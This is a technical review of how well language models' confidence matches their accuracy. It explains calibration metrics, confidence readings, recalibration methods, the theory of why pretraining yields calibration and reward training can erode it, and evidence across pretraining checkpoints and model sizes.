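# Why Language Models Differ in Confidence, and Whether Calibration Survives Fine-Tuning

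## Calibration and how a model's confidence is measured

Calibration is how closely a predictor's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days she gives a 20% chance, and so on. The same test applies to language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, and repeats. Those probabilities imply a confidence in the answer, and most chatbots will also state a confidence when asked. People and software use these signals to decide which answers to act on and which to check.

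Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition down in a form that much later work has kept. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. Perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

When a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers, since one answer, right or wrong, can't show whether 80% was the correct confidence.

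### From a diagram to a number

A reliability diagram shows how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The analyst sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The points fall below the diagonal where a model is overconfident and above it where the model is underconfident.

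Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. For $N$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 600 of them its confidence is 95%, and 90% of those answers are right. On the other 400 its confidence is 70%, and only half are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.20, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. The model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, and the 400 lower-confidence answers account for 8 of those points.

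The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. The model in the example scores about 0.17. Changing its two confidence levels to 90% and 50% would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.154. The Brier score would stay above zero because each group would still contain both right and wrong answers, all with the same confidence.

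Discrimination, which is distinct from calibration, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence is useless for picking out the answers to check. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation scores 1 and chance scores 0.5, as does the model that always assigns 60%. A model that assigns 99% when right and 98% when wrong scores 1, although it is extremely overconfident about its mistakes. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a case similar to the constant 60% model with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty. A constant confidence of 50%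 gave an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.50.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared several confidence signals from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the same 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. The confidence that the models stated in words had an ECE of 0.033 after recalibration, compared with 0.068 for agreement among repeated answers. Stated confidence had the lower ECE because it stayed close to the models' overall success rate. Agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones and had a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). This made it more useful for deciding which answers to double-check, despite its higher ECE.

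ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins. In wide bins, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. For example, half of a model's answers might have a confidence of 82% and be right 72% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 88% and are right 98% of the time. In a single bin from 80 to 90%, average confidence and average accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 85% raises the ECE to 0.10. Very narrow bins can make a model look miscalibrated by chance, because each bin holds few answers. With three answers in a bin, the accuracy there can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

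The choice of bins can noticeably change the ECE. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports ECEs from 0.133 to 0.156 for one set of confidences scored under five binning rules, although the three versions it compares ranked in the same order under every rule. For one of the signals that Ghosh and colleagues tested, going from fifteen bins to ten cut the ECE from 0.050 to 0.034. Guo and colleagues used fifteen bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two papers' ECEs therefore means little, though it may be meaningful when both ECEs come from the same questions and the same binning rule.

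Differences in accuracy also make it harder to compare models' calibration. If two models give 100% confidence to every answer and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.20 and 0.40, though they express confidence identically. A model with constant confidence $q$ and accuracy $a$ has an ECE of $|a-q|$. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the further apart two real models were in accuracy, the further apart they tended to be in ECE, with a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons. They propose, among other remedies, comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. One can object that the weaker model really is worse calibrated, since its confidence isn't lower to match its lower accuracy. That is correct for someone relying on its answers, but raw ECE can mislead someone asking which training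 method gives a model a better sense of its own limits.

### Five ways to read a model's confidence

All of these measures need a confidence for each answer, and there is more than one way to get it.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the answer probability, which the model assigns to the token or tokens of its answer. It works best on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where one token is the whole answer. It is harder to use on free text. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so three tokens at 90% each give only 73%. Longer answers therefore tend to score lower, and confidence in one answer is split between different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The token probabilities are also not always available. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity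 Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces among those that do not return them.

Kadavath and colleagues, working at Anthropic, introduced a reading called P(True). They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read off the probability of the "true" option. Researchers often rescale it so that the two options sum to one, as in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026):

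$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}$$

P(True) turns an answer of any length into a question with a one-token reply. Kadavath and colleagues found it poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% when the answer was the model's own and the prompt contained no worked examples, though adding examples helped.

Verbalized confidence is what the model states in words or as a percentage. Anyone can ask for it in a chat window, and it is the only one of these measures that ordinary users see. The percentages tend to cluster on a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Merdjanovska and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B used just eight different values when labeling a set of film reviews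 as positive or negative, and that more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. With so few values, an operator has few places to set a cut-off for discarding uncertain labels. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of the labels left an accuracy of 97.9%, but reaching 98% meant discarding 39.7%, the next available cut-off.

To measure sampling confidence, researchers ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree in meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had a second language model reduce each reply to a short answer, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as the same. If seven of ten replies give Paris, the confidence in Paris is 0.7. The method doesn't need access to token probabilities, but ten samples take roughly ten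 times as much computation as one and measure confidence only in steps of 0.1.

Abstention, when a model declines to answer or says "I don't know," is a behavioral sign of confidence that can contradict the numerical measures. Ghosh and colleagues offered their models one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. With a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-2(1-p)=3p-2$ points on average, which is positive whenever $p$ is above two-thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. The stated confidence, the decision to pass, or perhaps both were poor guides to what the models could do.

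Different ways of reading a model's confidence can give very different results on the same questions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the pretrained version of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They scored its confidence in all four options of each question. Its ECE was 0.062 by answer probability and 0.021 by P(True), which indicate good calibration, but 0.456 by stated percentage, which indicates very poor calibration. Whether a model is calibrated can therefore be judged only for a particular reading, task and version of the model.

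### The stages a model passes through

A model's confidence can depend on which version is measured, because the model goes through several rounds of training and each can change it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which tends to favor calibrated token probabilities. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Developers then turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on example answers, still by next-token prediction. In preference training, they push it towards the answers people like better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a separate reward model on people's choices and then train the language model to score well with it. In direct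 preference optimization (DPO), the language model learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Reasoning models usually go through a further round of reinforcement learning on mathematics or code problems, where they are rewarded when an automatic check finds the final answer correct. Researchers have repeatedly found assistants worse calibrated than the base models they came from. After release, a hospital or a bank may adapt the model to its own documents or tasks (downstream fine-tuning), and whoever runs it may store its weights in fewer bits to save memory and money (quantization), so its confidence may change again.

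### Adjusting confidence after training

Miscalibration can often be corrected with little computation and no retraining. This is called recalibration, and its simplest form is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues tested on image and text classifiers. Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each option, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. If two options have logits of 2 and 0, the model's confidence in the first is 88%, and setting $T=2$ lowers it to 73%. The order of the options never changes, so the model gives the same answers as before. The analyst chooses the $T$ that makes the right answers most probable on a set of labeled examples that the model did not train on. In one of Guo and colleagues' image classifiers, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It can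 do so only if the model is miscalibrated in a uniform way, such as being consistently overconfident, and only if later questions resemble the examples used to choose $T$.

A conformal threshold works differently. It does not correct the confidence; it uses it to decide which answers to keep on the table, so that the right one is among them at a chosen rate, called coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, lay out the recipe. For 90% coverage with 500 held-out examples it goes like this:

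1. Run the model on the 500 examples and give each a score: one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means a bad miss.
2. Sort the scores from low to high and take the 451st as the threshold. (The rule is to multiply 501 by 0.9 and round up.)
3. For a new question, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, that means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

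The set of kept answers then contains the right one at least 90% of the time, even if the model's confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right. But the poorer the guide, the larger the sets, until they are too large to be useful. The 90% is also an average over questions, so the sets can contain the right answer less often on hard kinds of question and more often on easy ones.

The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same source as the held-out ones and the model is the one that produced the scores. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) point out in *Continual Calibration* that fine-tuning changes the model's weights and therefore its scores, so the old threshold no longer comes with any guarantee. Likewise, a temperature fitted before fine-tuning is not guaranteed to calibrate the new model.

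Developers publish little about their models' calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds calibration results in none of them. Most of the evidence comes from outside researchers and bears on two questions. The first is why model families differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and whether the cause is the data, the size, or what developers do after pretraining. The second is how much of a model's calibration survives further training or compression.

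## Theory: which training objectives should produce calibration

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve a score, and the choice of score largely determines whether the model does best by giving honest probabilities. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the score is log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In reinforcement learning, the score is often one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Both scores favor models that know more, but they favor very different behavior when a model is unsure.

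### Log loss and right-or-wrong rewards

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. A is right with probability $q$, and the model gives A a probability of $p$. The log score is log loss with the sign flipped, so higher is better, and its expected value is

$$q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is $q/p-(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is below $q$ and negative when $p$ is above it. The peak is at $p=q$, so the model does best by giving A the probability that A is right.

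Now suppose the model picks an answer at random according to its own probabilities and earns a point if the answer is right. Its expected reward is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

This is a straight line in $p$ with slope $2q-1$. If $q$ is anything above one half, the line rises all the way to $p=1$. A model with a 51% chance of being right and a model with a 99% chance should both answer A every time. For $q$ = 70%, the two scores compare like this:

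| Probability given to A | Expected log score | Expected share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | 50% |
| 70% | −0.611 | 58% |
| 90% | −0.765 | 66% |
| 99% | −1.389 | 69.6% |
| 100% | −∞ | 70% |

Going from 70% to 99% gains the model almost 12 points of accuracy and more than doubles its log loss.

Statisticians call a score proper if honest probabilities give the best expected result. The Brier score is proper because, when an event has probability $q$ and the model gives it probability $p$, the expected score $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$ is lowest at $p=q$. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not proper, since a model can bring it to zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

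All this concerns the probability a model assigns to an answer. A model that answers A every time could still say "I'm 70% sure." A right-or-wrong reward neither penalizes nor encourages that statement.

### From tokens to meanings

Log loss scores a model's wording as well as its facts, so it isn't obvious that training a model to predict tokens should make its confidence in an answer, however the answer is phrased, match how often the answer is right.

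*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for why minimizing the training loss should produce a form of calibration. Consider the responses whose probability under the model exceeds some cut-off. Let $\delta$ be the gap between how often the model produces one of these responses and how often one appears in the training text. Suppose we multiply their probabilities by a common factor $s$, then rescale all probabilities so they sum to 1. At $s=1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ has magnitude $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change to $s$ in one direction lowers the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. Because the argument uses a single cut-off, its conclusion is much weaker than a low ECE.

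Nakkiran and colleagues, a team at Apple, extended this kind of reasoning to meanings. They begin by sorting every possible reply $z$ to a question into groups that share a meaning. The probability of a group $k$ is the total probability of its wordings:

$$P(k)=\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{group }k}p(z)$$

The model's confidence is the probability of its largest group, which is what sampling confidence estimates. This much is definition.

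Suppose that on some set of questions a model puts 70% on its top meaning but is right only 60% of the time. One can correct this by shrinking the probability of every wording of that meaning by the same factor until they total 60%, and scaling up everything else. This lowers the model's log loss by about 0.023 per question, from 0.696 to 0.673 if one counts only the choice between the top meaning and the rest. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when its log loss on them can't be lowered by any correction of this kind, meaning one that depends only on the model's confidence and raises or lowers the probability of its top meaning. They also proved an approximate version, in which nearly calibrated models are those whose log loss such corrections could barely reduce. The theorem holds for any model and any way of grouping replies,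 regardless of how the model was trained.

To connect this to training, they assume without proof that a pretrained model has already made every improvement of this kind that was easy for it to learn. This is weaker than assuming that the model is as good as it could be, since hard improvements may remain. They cite a related proof that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks leaves little to gain from those adjustments. This gives the assumption some support, but the proof concerns idealized minimization, and its guarantee does not extend to real training runs.

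One objection is that Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in image classifiers that were also trained with log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between these classifiers and language models to when developers stop training. Classifier developers care about accuracy and often keep training after log loss on new images starts to rise, whereas language model developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. If this is right, calibration depends on low log loss on new data, and fine-tuning with log loss does not protect calibration once a model starts to memorize its examples.

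It remains to say which repairs are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't simply shrink "all the answers that mean Paris." It has to start shifting probabilities at the first token, when "It" could still lead to "It's Paris" or "It's Rome." Let $g$ be the chance that the reply will end up in the favorite group once the model has written a given token. To multiply the weight of every wording in that group by $e^{\tau}$, the model must change each next-token probability like this:

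$$\text{new probability}\;\propto\;\text{old probability}\times\bigl[1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g\bigr]$$

A token that makes Paris certain gets the full factor, and a token that rules Paris out gets a factor of 1. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit on top of the model can compute the repair if it has access to $g$. A network could therefore compute the repair easily, but it is a conjecture that training would find it.

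Their main prediction, which they label a heuristic, combines these pieces. A pretrained model will be calibrated on meanings if it can predict, before it writes anything, how its own answers would be distributed over the possible meanings. It doesn't need to identify the correct meaning, so the condition can be tested without an answer key.

### The tests

If the prediction holds, pretrained models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models that reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought) may not be, because they often can't predict their answer before working through the steps. The theory does not predict whether models will be calibrated after preference training or reinforcement learning, since neither uses log loss.

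Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The four datasets covered grade-school math (GSM8K), mostly competition-level math (OpenMathInstruct-2), and factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). The researchers asked the models for a short answer or a full sentence, and on the math problems also for chain-of-thought. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and checked whether the most common meaning among them was right.

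Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Their calibration differed little between one-word and full-sentence answers, as expected if calibration depends on how well a model can predict the likely meaning of its answer. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

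Base and instruction-tuned models differ in many ways, so the team also compared three related models: Mistral-7B, a version of it after SFT, and a version after SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models did better. We would expect this if the loss function matters, since SFT keeps log loss and DPO drops it. But the comparison covers only one family of 7-billion-parameter models and one training recipe. The preprint's abstract attributes the miscalibration to "RL instruction-tuning," whereas in the ICLR 2026 version Nakkiran and colleagues attribute it to "instruction-tuning procedures." The newer phrase describes DPO more accurately, since DPO has no reinforcement learning loop, but it also includes SFT, which harmed calibration much less in the Mistral comparison.

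Chain-of-thought made the models miscalibrated on the math problems, and base models were underconfident. Their underconfidence follows from taking the most common answer. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of reasoning end in 42, and the other 20 make various mistakes that lead to different answers. The confidence in 42 is only 60%, but an answer that leads by that much is almost always right. Instruction-tuned models using chain-of-thought were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the harder ones. Math itself doesn't seem to cause the miscalibration, because the same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately.

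The most direct test of the condition used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can be trained with little compute while the original model stays fixed. For five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the researchers trained an adapter to take a grade-school math problem and immediately output the distribution of final answers that the original model would give. They did this for each of three answer styles, for a total of 15 cases. The original model was well calibrated in the cases where the adapter matched this distribution closely and poorly calibrated where it did not.

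Most of the failures were chain-of-thought cases, so the correlation partly restates the contrast between reasoning and answering directly. The more informative exception was the smallest model answering in full sentences. It could not easily predict its own answers and was poorly calibrated, although larger models were fine in that style. Fifteen cases from one model family on one dataset can't establish the mechanism, but they make it more credible than the theorems alone would.

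### What reward training does to a calibrated model

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has learned to imitate text. If developers trained it on reward alone, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal result would be a model that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of a response $y$, $\pi(y)$ its new probability and $r(y)$ its reward, training maximizes

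$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing, so $r(y)-\beta\ln[\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)]$ must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

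$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The reward therefore counts as evidence for an answer even if it is unrelated to whether the answer is true.

Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A 70% and answer B 30%, and A is right on 70% of such questions. Raters like how A sounds, so its reward is 1 higher than B's on every question, whether or not A is right. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds in favor of A are multiplied by $e^{1/0.5}=e^2\approx7.39$, rising from 2.33 to about 17.2, or a probability of 94.5%. A is still right 70% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by more than 24 percentage points. With a stronger penalty, $\beta=2$, the probability would only reach 79%, while with $\beta=0.1$ it would be above 99.99%.

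The formula multiplies an answer's weight by a common factor, as do the adjustments in Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem. A model is calibrated if no such adjustment can lower its log loss. Reward training makes this kind of adjustment to increase reward, even when it doesn't lower log loss.

Rewarding correct answers instead of human preferences doesn't necessarily solve this. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for both kinds of reward.

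In that derivation, the two cases differ only in where the reward comes from. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the model can't tell the questions where A is right from those where B is. A then gets an average reward of 0.7, and B gets 0.3. At $\beta=0.5$, this difference of 0.4 raises the probability of A from 70% to 84%.

The same formula can also produce underconfidence or no change. If the model can learn which answer is right on each question, the probability of the right answer rises to 94.5% where the model already favored it and to 76% where it didn't. The model's preferred answer is then always right, but its confidence is below 100%. If A and B earn equal rewards, their probabilities don't change.

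The formula describes an ideal end point, which real training can miss, partly because of details of the algorithm. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict chance outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. The popular algorithm GRPO made the models' probabilities overconfident, while PPO and RLOO left them well calibrated. GRPO takes the difference between each response's reward and the average reward for the same prompt, then divides it by the standard deviation of those rewards. Removing that division fixed the overconfidence. In theory, then, a model can be miscalibrated after reward training but doesn't have to be. Biased reward models or a collapse onto majority preferences can add to any miscalibration the formula predicts.

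### Why tests reward guessing

A calibrated model can still make many things up. Kalai and colleagues proved that if a pretrained model's probabilities match its training text, its error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, must be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could fix this by teaching the model to say "I don't know." In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated," by which they mean calibration to the training text. A model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure no longer matches that text, but its stated confidence can still match how often it is right.

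Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. Under right-or-wrong grading, a blank scores zero, while an answer with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. Declining to answer is therefore never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know."

They also had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and decline when the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so the safer version looks worse on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

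Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. Ghosh and colleagues' two-point penalty is the case where $t$ is two-thirds. In general, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right earns

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 preprint misprints the middle value as 2.)

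A single threshold only tests whether the model knows which side of it an answer falls on. At $t$ = 75%, a model gains nothing by distinguishing 80% from 95%. Using many thresholds changes that. Suppose a model states a confidence $c$, and the answer counts only when $c$ exceeds the threshold. It is convenient to use an equivalent scale on which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and declining earns $t$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is

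$$cz+\int_c^1 t\,dt=\tfrac12\bigl[1+z-(c-z)^2\bigr]$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term is the Brier score, so the average is highest when the stated confidence is honest. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a training reward in this way, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also adds a Brier term to a reward for correctness.

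A model may not act on a penalty that is only stated in its prompt. In Kalai and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

Smaller open models barely responded to the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 checkpoints with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when the prompt included the probability that their answer was right, so a lack of information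 about their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

The arithmetic behind the guessing argument is correct. The causal claim is that developers select and train models to score well on these benchmarks, and so end up with models that answer even when they are unsure. This is plausible, but it depends on how companies behave. It also concerns when models answer, which is separate from how confident they are. A student who answers every question on an exam can still know which answers were guesses.

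### What the theory leaves open

Log loss rewards a model for matching its training text, even when the text is wrong. If most documents on a subject repeat a misconception, a model can lower its loss by giving the misconception a high probability. For this kind of reason, Nakkiran and colleagues expect different behavior on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Their argument strictly covers only questions drawn from the same source as the training data, but they suggest that pretraining text is varied enough that models may behave as if they had also trained on ordinary trivia and math questions. This assumption is less safe for a hospital's internal records or an unusual prompt format.

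The theory is also limited to sampling confidence, which includes the answer probability on multiple-choice questions as a special case. It predicts nothing about the percentages a model states when asked, so a base model whose sampling confidence is well calibrated may still state poorly calibrated percentages.

The theory also gives model size no direct role. Among base models answering directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between calibration error and accuracy, which they used as a proxy for scale. Kadavath and colleagues, among others, had earlier found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The failure of the smallest Qwen model suggests that size could still matter indirectly, by making it easier for a model to predict its own answers.

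## Comparisons of pretrained models: data and scale

Log loss should favor calibrated probabilities, but the theory is little help in predicting how early in pretraining they appear, or whether larger models or different data improve them. Researchers have studied these questions in base models and in checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training.

### Calibration during pretraining

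Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a set of research models that all saw the same text in the same order. In next-token prediction on ordinary text, the model's ECE fell very early and stayed low while its accuracy kept rising, so a model can be well calibrated long before it is accurate. The model took longer to learn to predict the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and checkpoints from the first 1,000 steps were almost always wrong, whatever their confidence. On MMLU, accuracy barely improved, but calibration kept improving until the final checkpoint, where ECE rose. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this could be overfitting, but Pythia has no later checkpoints to test this.

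Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, found that calibration can also get worse during training. He trained GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, for 3,000 steps on Wikipedia articles and repeated the run with five random seeds. Along the way he measured next-token ECE and how concentrated the model's predictions were. The second measure is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities $p$ and a uniform guess $u$ over all $V$ tokens:

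$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,u)=\ln V-H(p)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when every token is equally likely. The divergence is zero for a uniform guess and grows as the model puts more probability on fewer tokens. Durai divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Divergence from uniform | ECE on Wikipedia text | ECE on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
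| Early learning | 50–1,500 | 9.471 | 0.0049 | 0.033 |
| Rising confidence | 1,550–2,900 | 9.523 | 0.0058 | 0.040 |
| Plateau | 2,950–3,000 | 9.529 | 0.0057 | 0.040 |

In all five runs, the model became more confident and less calibrated between the first phase and the second. Durai advises developers not to release second-phase checkpoints, but ECE rose by only 0.0009 on Wikipedia text and 0.007 on news, which would make little difference to most users. The plateau also lasts just 50 steps, and the phases are partly a product of the method. The algorithm looks for peaks in the confidence curve and divides training into thirds if it finds none, so it would report three phases for almost any curve.

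Calibration is more stable in much larger models. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B. Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 51.9% after 0.59 trillion tokens to 65.6% after 5.93 trillion. To measure a form of sampling confidence, Wang and colleagues searched for ten high-probability replies to each question and added up the probabilities of those with the same meaning. In the later checkpoints, this confidence had an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.07 on two sets of trivia questions. They also fitted a recalibration on checkpoints from the first 30% of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining and applied it to checkpoints from 40% onward. It cut ECE on TriviaQA from 0.069 to below 0.02, so the early correction still worked after the model had learned much more.

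One reason is that easy questions tend to stay easy. Wang and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers to predict which questions a later checkpoint would answer correctly. The AUROC was still 0.832, compared with 0.884 using the later checkpoint's own confidence. They then looked only at questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. If confidence follows what a model currently knows, it should be higher at the checkpoint with the right answer. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, it was higher there about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model can therefore have low ECE throughout pretraining even if its confidence only loosely follows changes in its knowledge.

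Base models were poor at stating a confidence when asked, so Wang and colleagues trained adapters to make them do it. An adapter trained on Olmo 3 7B at 10% of pretraining had an AUROC of 0.870 when attached to the finished base model, almost as good as an adapter trained on the finished model (0.885). An adapter trained on the finished model had an AUROC of only 0.671 when attached to the 10% checkpoint. They suggest that the internal features an early adapter relies on tend to persist, whereas a late adapter can rely on features that the early model had not yet formed.

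### Do larger models judge themselves better?

The belief that larger models are better calibrated owes much to Kadavath and colleagues, who tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, the ECE of the answer probability fell as models grew. Larger models were also better at judging their own answers. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were more accurate than answers in general, and the difference widened with size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. In 2026, Xia and colleagues listed six papers in support of the view that calibration improves with scale.

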